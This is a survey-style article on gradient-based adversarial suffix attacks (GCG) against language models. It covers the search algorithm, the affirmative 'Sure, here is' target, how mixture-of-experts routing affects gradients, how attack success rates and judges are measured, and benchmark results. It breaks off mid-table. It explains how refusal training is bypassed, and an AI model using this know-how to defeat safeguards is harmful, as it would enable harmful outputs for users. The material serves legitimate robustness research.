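# Gradient-based adversarial suffix attacks and how model architecture affects their success

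## What a suffix attack is and what the studies compare

A gradient-based adversarial suffix attack is a way to get a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The attacker leaves the request unchanged and adds a string of tokens after it. Tokens are the words and word fragments in which a model reads and writes text. A computer search picks the tokens using the model's gradients, and the resulting adversarial suffix usually looks like gibberish to a person. The best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), dates from 2023, when most open chat models shared one basic design. Many newer models have a different design, and researchers have since asked whether a model's design makes the attack easier or harder.

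Suffix attacks target safety training. Developers first train a language model on large amounts of internet text, some of it objectionable, and then train it further on examples and human preferences so that it declines harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. This further training changes what the model tends to write but does not reliably remove the knowledge that a harmful answer would draw on, so an attack that targets the opening words of a reply can work.

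*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which searches for the suffix that makes one fixed agreeing opening as probable as possible. This opening, called the affirmative target, is typically "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The rest of the reply is not part of the objective. An ordinary chat model writes one token at a time, each conditioned on all the text before it, so Zou and colleagues expected that a model that began by agreeing would go on to answer. They reported that it often did, as if the opening had switched the model into a different "mode". People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already tried telling models to begin with "Sure", with modest success.

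Zou and colleagues did not use a complete harmful answer as the target because it would tie the search to one wording when many would do, and the resulting suffix would be of little use for other requests. They also decided against the single token "Sure", because a suffix could make it likely by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. Restating the request in the target keeps the model on the subject. A model that starts by agreeing tends to go on to give a harmful answer, but some replies open with the affirmative target and then decline, which is called reversion to refusal below.

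### From swapped letters to GCG

Most of GCG's parts come from older work on fooling text classifiers. A gradient measures how fast a model's loss, its numerical error, changes as the input changes. This is easy to exploit with images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but text can only change by whole characters. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) represents each character as a row of zeros with a single one, and uses the gradient to estimate how every possible character swap would change the loss. One backward pass through the model gives all the estimates, whereas testing the swaps directly would take one run of the model for each. In one of the paper's examples, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a news story about Soweto from the category World, at 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, at 95%.

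HotFlip tailors its changes to one piece of text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of estimate to find a short string that works on any input. Three words placed in front of film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search needed full access to a model, but the strings it found also worked on other models in every task tested.

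In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) wanted to find out what a model had already learned, not to attack it. They searched for extra tokens that would bring out that knowledge in fill-in-the-blank questions. With such a prompt, the model RoBERTa classified film reviews with 91% accuracy without further training. The gradient only estimates a token's effect, so their procedure uses it to shortlist tokens and then runs the model on each candidate to get the exact effect.

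GCG keeps AutoPrompt's shortlist and exact check, but it considers swaps at every position at each step, while AutoPrompt picks one position in advance. Zou and colleagues found that this seemingly minor change made a large difference. Until then, automatic search had worked poorly against safety-trained chat models, and some researchers had reported that they could not produce reliable attacks with it.

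### Dense, mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

Most of the models in these studies are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. GCG's first targets, Vicuna and Llama 2, were dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many feed-forward networks, called experts, in a layer where a dense model has one. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the K highest-scoring ones run, which is called top-K routing. This lets the model hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token. *RouteHijack* (Xu and Belguith, 2026) sorts MoE models into three forms: plain sparse routing (Mixtral), sparse routing with shared experts (DeepSeekMoE), and routing that selects experts group by group (Pangu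 Pro MoE).

*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) aims to make each expert more specialised. It splits the experts into smaller ones, which gives the router many more possible combinations. There are 120 ways to pick 2 experts out of 16, but about 4.4 billion ways to pick 8 out of 64 experts a quarter of the size. It also sets some experts aside as shared. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), every token goes to the shared experts as well as its routed ones, and the shared experts are meant to capture knowledge common to many contexts.

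Grouped routing is meant to spread work across chips. Experts usually sit on different chips, and under ordinary top-K routing a token's experts may all be on the same few chips, leaving the others idle. *Pangu Pro MoE* (Huawei, 2025) therefore divides 64 routed experts into eight equal groups, and the router picks one from each. The model also has four shared experts, so grouped routing and shared experts can be combined.

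In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each expert either runs for a token or does not, and Xu and Belguith argue that this all-or-nothing choice disturbs the gradients on which GCG depends. The claim is hard to test, partly because it is not obvious what size of dense model to use for comparison. Pangu Pro MoE, for example, has 72 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for any one token, so a case could be made for either size. The two models would also need the same safety training, which models from different developers almost never have.

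Diffusion language models, which can be dense or MoE, differ from ordinary models in how they generate text. An ordinary model writes its reply from left to right. A diffusion model of the common masked kind starts with a reply of all blanks and fills them in over several passes, so it may settle a word near the end before one near the beginning. This matters for the affirmative target in suffix attacks, because if the opening words need not come first, it is less clear that an agreeing start will commit the model to the rest of the reply.

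### How the studies count a success

Nearly all the results are attack success rates (ASRs). An ASR is the share of test requests for which a judge counts the model's reply as harmful compliance. The judge can be a list of phrases, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. An ASR therefore depends on the requests and the judge as well as on the attack and the model.

Zou and colleagues built the AdvBench set of requests to test GCG. It has 500 harmful strings that the model has to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful instructions, for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. The instructions are repetitive. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 in the set they examined. A suffix that works on one of those will probably work on the rest, so the set has fewer independent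 tests than its size suggests.

HarmBench, the set that Mazeika and colleagues assembled, has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images. Under its criteria a reply succeeds if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if the computer code it writes would not run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to keep a model's safety apart from its competence. StrongREJECT, from Souly and colleagues, has 313 prompts with answers that a person can check, and its standard is how much use the reply would be to an attacker. A language model acts as judge and fills in a rubric:

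score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the ratings of how specific and how convincing a reply is range from 0 to 1. An incoherent reply scores about as low as a refusal. A weak model can therefore look safer on this measure than on HarmBench because it answers badly, which matters when a study compares models of different ability.

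Keyword judges are cheaper to run and cruder. *GuidedBench* (2025) includes one of each common kind. The first counts an attack as failed if the reply contains any phrase from a list of refusals, and the second counts it as successful if the reply contains any phrase from a list of agreeing words. In an invented example, a tester sends a model ten requests with suffixes and gets the following replies.

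| What the reply does | Number of replies | Judge that looks for refusal phrases | Judge with a usefulness rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees and answers in detail | 3 | success | failure only if vague; here success |
| Agrees, then drifts into unrelated text | 2 | success | failure |
| Repeats the request without answering it | 1 | success | failure |
| Agrees, then declines with "I cannot" | 2 | failure | failure |
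| Declines from the start | 2 | failure | failure |
| ASR | 10 | 60% | 30% |

A judge that checks for agreeing phrases would give an ASR of 70%, because it counts the two replies that revert to refusal as successes and the one that only repeats the request as a failure. The ASR also depends on the length of the replies. If the tester cuts each one off after a few words, "I cannot" never appears in the two reverting replies, and the ASR under the refusal-phrase judge rises from 60% to 80%. Mazeika and colleagues found that this setting alone could change the ASR under phrase matching by up to 30%, and they fixed the length at 512 tokens.

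The measured success rate of an attack depends on which judge scores the replies. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on 50 AdvBench requests against three dense models and applied several judges to the replies. A judge that looks for refusal phrases gave success rates of 34% for Llama 2-7B, 90% for Vicuna-7B and 74% for Qwen3-8B. A language model following the StrongREJECT rubric gave 18%, 34% and 28%. The gap between Llama 2 and Vicuna, which might be attributed to the models, shrinks from 56 points to 16 when the judge changes. Vicuna also scored 24% on the rubric with no suffix, so most of its 34% can't be credited to GCG. The sample is small, and Nguyen and colleagues had not validated their version of the rubric judge against human labels, but I would not compare two architectures across papers that used different judges.

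Researchers have measured how far judges can be trusted. Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies from 1 to 5, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overrated the replies by 0.48 on average, while the HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT rubric were each off by about 0.01. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on 400 replies, some of them to GCG attacks. StrongREJECT matched the human labels 89.5% of the time and HarmBench 88.3%. Even these judges get roughly one reply in nine or ten wrong, which is enough to produce a difference of a few points between two models.

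The number of attempts can change an ASR as much as the choice of judge does. Many studies count a request as a success if the attack works in any one of several replies. Nguyen and colleagues show that if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works on 1% of attempts therefore reaches an ASR of about 60% when each request gets 90 attempts.

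Studies also differ in whether they optimise a suffix for one request or for several. In the individual setting, the search runs separately for each request. This is slow, taking Mazeika and colleagues about 20 minutes per request on a model of 7 billion parameters, which helps to explain why many test sets are small. A universal suffix comes from a single search over several requests. Zou and colleagues optimised one over 25 harmful instructions and then tested it on 100 others not used in the search. Individual and universal ASRs are not interchangeable, because the first measures how often a search succeeds and the second measures how many requests a single suffix works on.

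A test is white-box when the attacker has the weights and gradients of the model under attack. In a transfer test, the attacker searches for a suffix on one model and applies it to another, often a commercial model whose weights are secret. In a white-box test, architecture affects both the gradients that guide the search and the model's response to the finished suffix. In a transfer test, the search does not use the target's gradients, so a router that would disrupt a search on the target does not give it that protection against a suffix found on another model.

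## What the mathematics says about the search for a suffix

GCG treats the attack as a minimisation problem. The quantity it minimises, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model opens its reply with the affirmative target. If the target consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, then

loss = −log p(t₁ | prompt) − log p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) − … − log p(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where the prompt is the request followed by the suffix. Each term assumes that the model has already written the earlier target tokens. Suppose a harmless target has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole target then has a probability of 0.072 and a loss of 2.63. Most of that comes from the first token, so a suffix that raises the first probability to 0.5 and leaves the others alone cuts the loss to 1.02. Once the loss drops below 0.69 (the natural logarithm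 of 2), the target as a whole has a probability above one half. Every token in it must then be more likely than not, and a model that always picks its most probable token will write the target in full.

The loss does not measure anything the model writes after the target. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, describe the target as only a proxy for the harmful behaviour that the attacker wants. In their baseline runs, GCG reached a lower average loss on Llama 2-7B (0.35) than on Gemma 3-4B (0.49), but its ASR was also lower on Llama 2 (58%, compared with 81% on Gemma). Comparing two architectures by loss alone could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

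### One step of the search

The ideal way to improve a suffix would be to try every possible single-token swap and keep the best. For a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the size of Llama 2's, that takes about 640,000 runs of the model for one improvement. GCG uses gradients to avoid most of them. Each step has four parts:

1. **Gradient.** GCG represents each suffix token as a row of zeros with a single one (a one-hot row), as HotFlip does with characters. One backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry.
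2. **Shortlist.** At each position in the suffix, GCG keeps the k tokens with the most negative gradient entries, which are the ones that should lower the loss most.
3. **Exact evaluation.** It draws a batch of swaps at random from the shortlists and runs the model on each one to get its true loss.
4. **Replacement.** It makes the swap with the lowest true loss and starts again from the new suffix.

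Zou and colleagues used shortlists of 256 tokens, batches of 512 and 500 steps. Twenty positions with 256 tokens each give 5,120 shortlisted swaps, so each step tests a tenth of them and less than a thousandth of all possible swaps. A full run requires 256,000 evaluations, which account for nearly all the computation.

The first part may look impossible, since there is no such thing as a slightly different token. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain why the gradient exists anyway. A model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which it looks up in a table. A lookup has no gradient. But multiplying the one-hot row by the table gives exactly the same embedding, and multiplication does have a gradient. The model can therefore process a mixture of, say, 0.9 of one token and 0.1 of another, even though nobody could type it. If a is the current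 token and v a candidate, the estimate is

estimated change in loss = g · (E(v) − E(a))

where E is a token's embedding and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current embedding. E(a) is the same for every candidate at a given position, so only g · E(v) affects the ranking.

In GCG, the gradient influences the search only by keeping tokens off the shortlist. Order within the shortlist doesn't matter in the original algorithm, because it draws its batch uniformly at random. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) applies the algorithm to a vocabulary of two tokens, where any shortlist of two or more contains every token, so the gradient ranking has no effect.

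In the fourth part, Zou and colleagues' algorithm takes the best swap in the batch without comparing it with the current suffix, so the loss can go up from one step to the next. The version in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* keeps the old prompt when no candidate improves on it. GCG also doesn't keep track of the suffixes it has already tried, and Li and colleagues found that about 6% of the suffixes it evaluated were repeats.

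### How the linear estimate misranks a swap

A small invented example shows all four parts at work. A user asks for a pancake recipe, the target is "Sure, here is a pancake recipe", and the suffix is a single token, currently "!". Embeddings have two coordinates, (a, b), and the toy model's loss is

loss = 0.2 + (a − 1)² + b²

The loss is lowest at (1, 0). The current token is at (0, 0), where the loss is 1.20 and the target has a probability of 30%. The gradient there is (−2, 0), so the estimated change in loss for any candidate is −2 times its first coordinate.

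| Token | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "!" (current) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| "blue" | (2, 2) | −4.0 | +4.00 | 0.6% |
| "kindly" | (1.2, 0.9) | −2.4 | −0.15 | 35% |
| "please" | (0.8, 0.3) | −1.6 | −0.87 | 72% |
| "cold" | (−0.5, 0.2) | +1.0 | +1.29 | 8% |

The gradient correctly rules out "cold" but ranks the other three tokens in reverse order. With a shortlist of three, GCG evaluates all of them exactly and selects "please", which raises the probability of the target to 72%. A shortlist of two omits "please", so GCG selects "kindly" and the probability barely rises. With a shortlist of one, GCG selects "blue" and the probability falls to 0.6%.

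The estimates for the top three are impossible, because a negative log-probability can't go below zero and so a loss of 1.20 can't fall by 1.6, let alone 4. The estimate extends the slope at the current token in a straight line, but the true loss curves. Li and colleagues express this as a Taylor expansion, in which the true change equals the linear estimate plus a remainder that depends on the distance between the two embeddings. The remainder is negligible for a small move, but tokens are fixed points, and the nearest useful one may be far away. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses gradients to look for tokens that make models malfunction, attributes inaccurate estimates to the same cause.

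The estimate can also rank a long move in a mediocre direction above a short move in a good one, because a dot product is the length of g times the length of the move times the cosine of the angle between them. In the example, "blue" is 2.83 units away and 45 degrees off the direction of steepest descent, while "please" is 0.85 units away and 21 degrees off. *TAO-Attack* (2026) argues that GCG's ranking mixes up distance and direction, and that the search therefore wastes effort on large, badly aimed swaps.

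Li and colleagues also measured how bad the gradient ranking is. They optimised a one-token suffix for 100 steps, and every tenth step they ranked the 64 shortlisted tokens twice, by gradient and by true loss. Over the resulting 640 pairs of ranks, the concordance was 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

The near-zero concordance covers only 64 tokens that had already made the shortlist, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. A gradient could be good at separating promising tokens from hopeless ones and still be poor at ordering the promising ones, much as an entrance exam can work well yet predict little about the grades of those who pass. Bad ordering within the shortlist does not hurt the original GCG algorithm, which draws from it uniformly. GCG does worse when good tokens are left off the shortlist, as "please" was in the example with a shortlist of two. A concordance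 near zero makes such omissions likely, since tokens just outside the cut-off probably differ little from those just inside, but Li and colleagues' figure does not count them. The figure also comes from a one-token suffix, where a swap replaces the entire suffix. The gradient's estimate might be better for a 20-token suffix, where a swap changes a smaller part of the input.

Misranking also makes one failed run weak evidence that a model resists the attack. The search changes one token at a time and keeps the best of a random batch, so its result can vary greatly with the starting text, and a bad start may be the only reason it failed. Cardoso and colleagues used GCG on Gemma 2 2B for a purpose unrelated to jailbreaks, to find text that strongly activates a particular internal feature of the model. The starting text strongly affected whether they found any, and searches run side by side often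 ended with drastically different losses.

### Several requests at once

For a universal suffix, GCG minimises the sum of the losses for all the requests. Zou and colleagues clip each request's gradient to unit length, which stops one steep loss from dominating the shortlist. They do not clip the losses when they evaluate the shortlist exactly, so a request with a large loss can still dominate the final choice. Their algorithm starts with a single request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the previous ones. They found this worked better than using every request from the start.

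One possible reason is that the requests pull the suffix in different directions. The cosine of the angle between two gradients measures this:

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

A cosine of 1 means the same small step is best for both requests, and a cosine of 0 means the best step for one has no first-order effect on the other. A negative cosine is called gradient conflict because the step that lowers one loss fastest raises the other. This definition and the example below come from vector arithmetic, not from research on suffix attacks.

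Suppose two harmless requests, one for a recipe and one for a poem, have gradients (−0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). Both gradients have unit length, so clipping doesn't change them, and their cosine similarity is −0.96. There are three candidate tokens, each described by its move from the current embedding.

| Candidate | Move | Change for the recipe | Change for the poem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
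| A | (1, 0) | −0.8 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| B | (0, 1) | +0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| C | (1, 1) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

A search for the recipe alone would pick A and gain 0.8. A search for both requests picks C, a longer move that gains only 0.2 for each, because the two gradients mostly cancel. Their average is (−0.1, −0.1), which has a length of 0.14, while each gradient has a length of 1. If the gradients were exactly opposite, their average would be zero and, according to the linear estimate, no swap could help both requests.

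When the average gradient is small, the search is harder because the available gains have shrunk while the remainder in the Taylor expansion has not. An error of 0.3 in the estimate is tolerable when the best swap gains 0.8, but it can outweigh the gain when the best swap gains 0.2 for each request. The small gradient does not hurt the search by itself, because GCG ranks tokens, and multiplying every estimate by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged.

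Progress on a universal suffix can also slow when the requests' gradients don't conflict. If 25 requests have gradients of unit length at right angles to one another, every cosine is zero, but a step along the average gradient lowers each loss only a fifth as fast as a step of the same length chosen for that request alone. With n such requests, the factor is 1/√n. Slow progress therefore doesn't prove conflict, and a study has to measure the cosines to show it. The study should also state the space in which it measured them, since the angle between two gradients can differ between the embedding coordinates and the one-hot entries.

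In *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, Zhang and Wei (2024) similarly argue that GCG is unstable across requests because different requests suit different suffixes. They ran GCG on five different sets of 20 AdvBench requests and tested each resulting suffix on 100 requests. The best suffix from each run reached an average ASR of 73% on Vicuna-7B, under a judge that looks for refusal phrases, but the standard deviation between runs was 15 points, compared with 5 points on Mistral-7B. Both are dense models, so routing between experts cannot explain the spread. Smoothing the gradients over successive steps raised average success, which fits Zhang and Wei's explanation, but smoothing would also help if the gradients were merely noisy. They report success rates, not cosines between gradients, so experiments on why attacks fail are needed to establish whether the gradients conflict in practice.

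Objectives can also conflict within a single request. For example, an attack might aim to make an agreeing opening likely and a later refusal unlikely, and the same cosine shows whether a small step can improve both.

### The gradient of a mixture-of-experts layer

Everything so far applies to any model with gradients. An MoE layer adds a complication, because part of its calculation is a choice. Xu, Belguith and colleagues give the standard formula. For an input x, the router computes a score sᵢ for each expert and turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. It then selects the set T of the K experts with the highest scores. The output of the layer is

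y = Σ wᵢ eᵢ(x), summed over the experts i in T

where eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and wᵢ its weight. Xu and colleagues note that implementations differ in the weights. Some use the probabilities pᵢ as they are, so that normalisation happens before selection. Others rescale them after selection so that the weights of the chosen experts add up to 1.

The gradients follow from this formula by the product rule. What comes next is a derivation from the formula and not a result that Xu and colleagues report. As x changes slightly, y changes for two reasons:

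change in y = Σ wᵢ × (change in eᵢ) + Σ eᵢ × (change in wᵢ), both summed over T

The first sum is the gradient through the chosen experts, which are ordinary feed-forward networks. The second is the gradient through the router, which sets the experts' weights. Both are intact, so gradients can pass through an MoE layer. Part of the gradient also bypasses the experts, because a transformer layer adds its output to its input. Attention carries gradients between tokens as it does in a dense model, and any shared experts behave like a dense layer.

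The formula for the gradient has no term for a change in T. Unless two scores are exactly tied at the cut-off, a small enough change in x leaves the same experts selected, so the derivative of the selection is zero. At a tie, the output can jump, and there is no derivative. Swapping a token is a larger change, which can push one expert's score past another's so that a different network processes the token. The gradient contains no information about what that network would do.

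How much the gradient contains about the experts left out depends on the normalisation. Let j be an expert outside T.

- With normalisation before selection, raising sⱼ increases the total by which the softmax divides, so every chosen expert's weight falls a little. The derivative of y with respect to sⱼ is −pⱼ y. Expert j's score therefore enters the gradient, but its output eⱼ does not.
- With normalisation after selection, the weights depend only on the scores of the chosen experts. The derivative with respect to sⱼ is exactly zero. If K is 1, the single weight is always 1, and the router contributes nothing to the gradient at all.

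The extra information in the first case can mislead an attacker. Suppose a layer has three experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 and selects the two highest. The experts' outputs are held fixed at 1, 1 and 6. A token swap raises the third expert's score by 0.2, to 1.1, so it replaces the second.

| | Normalised before selection | Normalised after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Output before the swap (experts 1 and 2) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
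| Linear estimate of the output after the swap | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| True output after the swap (experts 1 and 3) | 1.94 | 2.45 |

If a larger output makes the target more likely, this is an excellent swap. The linear estimate is zero with one kind of weight and has the wrong sign with the other. If the score had risen by only 0.05, the router would have kept the same two experts and the estimate would have been accurate. With routing, the estimate is about as good as in a dense layer until the selection of experts changes, and then it can be completely wrong.

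Grouped routing selects experts in the same way within each group, so the analysis applies to each group separately. In a full model, the router selects experts for every token in every MoE layer, and swapping one suffix token can change many of those selections at once.

### What exact evaluation recovers

Xu and colleagues go further than this derivation and state that top-K routing makes GCG's optimisation unstable and ineffective. The derivation supports their premise that the selection has no useful derivative. But that premise doesn't show that the optimisation is ineffective, because GCG never relies on the gradient for its final decision.

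GCG evaluates each candidate by running the whole model on the new suffix. The router selects experts again, so the loss includes every change in routing that affects the target. In the three-expert example, the swap would have an estimated benefit of zero or less, but if it reached the batch, GCG would measure its real benefit and could choose it. Discrete routing can therefore make the proposed candidates worse without making the choice among them less accurate. Exact evaluation misses only the routing changes that come after the affirmative target, and the loss ignores that part of the reply in a dense model too.

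The effect of worse proposals depends on how many good swaps remain on the shortlist. Suppose, for illustration, that each step draws 512 swaps independently and that a given fraction of the shortlist would lower the loss.

| Share of shortlisted swaps that help | Chance that a batch contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 40% |

If routing halved the share of good swaps from 1% to 0.5%, the search would hardly slow down, though it would have fewer good swaps to choose from. A tenfold cut, to 0.1%, would make most steps useless. With an uninformative gradient, GCG would need many more steps but could still make progress, because it would shortlist tokens effectively at random and compute the exact loss for some of them.

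Some experimental evidence supports the idea that rough proposals are enough. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, replaced GCG's true gradient with an approximation and kept the exact evaluation. They point out that the approximation only has to get enough useful tokens onto the shortlist. On HarmBench requests, the two versions' ASRs differed by at most about 2 points on each of three models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 2-7B. The approximation may have been rough, because in a separate test that changed embeddings directly instead of swapping tokens, the same kind of prediction had a cosine of only about 0.4 with the true gradient on Qwen2.5-3B.

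This evidence applies only partly to MoE models, because all three models tested are dense. The searches also ran for 25 steps, while Zou and colleagues used 500, so the approximation might fall behind in a longer search. On Qwen3-4B, both versions succeeded on about 5% of requests or fewer, so a difference between them would be hard to detect. Ciosek and colleagues also tested random suffixes, which did far worse than GCG on Qwen2.5-3B (6% against 49%). However, those suffixes weren't produced by a search, so the result doesn't show how GCG would perform if it proposed candidates at random but still chose among them exactly. That test would be the closest equivalent in a dense model to a router that made the gradient useless.

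The bigger difference is that a gradient taken through a router leaves out the benefit of bringing in a new expert, whereas an approximate gradient can be wrong about any swap. If refusal depends heavily on which experts run, as Xu and colleagues argue, the gradient may give GCG no basis for shortlisting the swaps that matter most. The omission matters little if refusal depends mainly on what the chosen experts and the attention layers compute. The formula is the same in both cases, so only measurements on MoE models can show which is true.

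Those measurements need a dense baseline, because the linear estimate is already poor without routing. A researcher could measure the additional error by repeating Li and colleagues' ranking test on an MoE model and a comparable dense one. The test would include randomly drawn tokens as well as shortlisted ones, and would record which swaps changed the selected experts. If routing is the problem, the estimates should be markedly worse for swaps that changed the experts than for others that move the embedding equally far.

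## White-box experiments on dense models

Dense models have no router, so the differences among them show how much ASR can vary for other reasons. In white-box tests, GCG's ASR ranges from 0% to over 90% on dense models of about the same size. Some of the widest gaps are between models built on the same underlying network. The claim that MoE models resist the attack because of their design therefore requires evidence of a difference that this variation could not produce.

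### Vicuna and Llama 2 in the original paper

Zou and colleagues ran GCG on Vicuna-7B and Llama 2-7B. The two models have the same architecture, because Vicuna is a Llama model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's outputs. They differ mainly in training, and Meta put far more work into making Llama 2 refuse harmful requests.

| Test | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string, one search per string | 88% | 57% |
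| Harmful instruction, one search per instruction | 99% | 56% |
| Universal suffix, on the 25 instructions used in the search | 100% | 88% |
| Universal suffix, on 100 other instructions | 98% | 84% |

Later papers quote the individual and universal results interchangeably, so Llama 2's ASR may appear as 56% in one place and 88% in another. The original paper contributes to the confusion because the ASRs its overview gives for harmful instructions, 100% and 88%, are the universal suffix's results on the 25 instructions used to find it. The gap between the two models is 43 points with individual suffixes but only 14 points with a universal suffix on new instructions.

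One universal suffix did better on Llama 2 than separate searches did, which is odd because each separate search has only one request to satisfy. Perhaps a suffix that has to work on 25 requests cannot depend on the quirks of a single target sentence. The result could also be luck, because the universal ASR comes from only one suffix. Zhang and Wei's repeated runs on Vicuna, described earlier, had a standard deviation of 15 points. Mazeika and colleagues later found the opposite on Llama 2, with an ASR of 34.5% for individual suffixes and 20% for universal ones.

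Zou and colleagues also tested AutoPrompt, GCG's predecessor, with the same batch size and number of steps. On Vicuna it nearly matched GCG, with an individual ASR of 95%. On Llama 2 its universal ASR on new instructions was 35%, compared with GCG's 84%. A weaker search is enough for a model that is easy to attack, so Vicuna is poorly suited to detecting small differences in search quality. The same would be true of an MoE model with little safety training. Its router could make the gradient much less useful without changing the ASR much.

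### The HarmBench comparison

Mazeika and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, with GCG results for 19 dense models. They tested every model on the same requests and judged the responses with the same trained classifier. Each model always generated its most probable token. The table covers 16 of the models and the 200 "standard" requests, which resemble those in AdvBench. For families with several sizes, the figures run from smallest to largest.

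| Model | Sizes | ASR with no suffix | Individual GCG | Universal GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 0%, 0.5%, 0% | 34.5%, 28%, 36% | 20%, 8.7%, 5.5% |
| Vicuna | 7B, 13B | 21.5%, 13.5% | 90%, 87% | 85.2%, 80.2% |
| Koala | 7B, 13B | 49.5%, 29.5% | 82.5%, 83% | 78.7%, 77.3% |
| Orca 2 | 7B, 13B | 41%, 44% | 56%, 58% | 46.3%, 28.8% |
| Baichuan 2 | 7B, 13B | 14%, 12.5% | 80.5%, 87% | 62.8%, 74% |
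| Qwen | 7B, 14B | 7%, 9.5% | 79.5%, 83.5% | 73.3%, 75.5% |
| Mistral | 7B | 46% | 88% | 83.9% |
| Zephyr | 7B | 83% | 90.5% | 82.7% |
| R2D2 | 7B | 1% | 0% | 0.5% |

Vicuna, Koala and Orca 2 are fine-tuned Llama models, so they and Llama 2 have almost the same architecture. Even so, individual GCG's success rate against the 7-billion-parameter versions of these four models ranges from 34.5% to 90%.

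Size matters much less. The largest gap within a family is 8 points, between the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, and the 70B version is easier to attack. With 200 requests, sampling error could produce a gap that large. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within six families and four attack methods, and concluded that training data and procedures matter far more. In the universal results, Llama 2's ASR falls from 20% to 5.5% as the model grows and Orca 2's also falls, but Baichuan 2's rises and Qwen's barely changes. Larger size may make it harder to find one suffix for many requests in some families, but the table shows no general pattern.

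The most informative comparison is between Zephyr and R2D2, which both started from Mistral 7B. Zephyr's developers trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harmful outputs, while Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 to refuse by running GCG against it throughout its fine-tuning. GCG's ASR was 90.5% on Zephyr and 0% on R2D2, so training alone can move a dense model's ASR across almost the entire range. GCG could not bring the loss down on R2D2 because the model had learned to give GCG's target a low probability. But in the same tests, two attacks that use a language model to rewrite the request in ordinary English succeeded against R2D2 57.5% and 76.5% of the time.

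Some models had high ASRs under GCG mainly because they already complied without a suffix, as the no-suffix column shows. Zephyr complied with 83% of the requests without one, so GCG added only 7.5 points. For SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter model without specific safety training, GCG raised the ASR from 74% to 75%. By contrast, GCG added 72.5 points on Qwen-7B. Two models can therefore have similar ASRs under GCG even though the suffix defeated a working refusal mechanism in one and the other hardly had one.

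A low white-box ASR can also understate a model's vulnerability. GCG succeeded on 56% of requests when it searched on Orca 2-7B directly, but suffixes found on other models succeeded against it on 82.4%. Searching with Orca 2's own gradients was a less effective way to find suffixes that worked. An MoE model's low white-box ASR might likewise reflect a failed search rather than a safer model.

The type of request matters as well. HarmBench also has contextual requests, which come with a supporting document, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

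| Type of request | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2-7B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 34.5% | 55.5 points |
| Contextual | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Copyright | 2% | 3% | −1 point |
| All | 65.5% | 32.5% | 33 points |

Llama 2's advantage more than halves on contextual requests, perhaps because its safety training contained fewer of them. Both models have low copyright results because the judge requires the actual text, which a small model may not be able to reproduce. As a result, the gap between the two models is 33 points overall but 55.5 on standard requests, and a paper may report either figure.

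### Newer models and the claim about size

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about size. They attacked Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama 3.2-1B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, running each attack with ten random seeds. Their test sets were AdvBench and a collection of GPT-4o-written requests for harmful code. They scored the replies in two ways, by searching for refusal phrases and by having GPT-4o judge them.

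| Model | Requests | ASR, refusal phrases | ASR, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Code | 92.7% | 66.1% |
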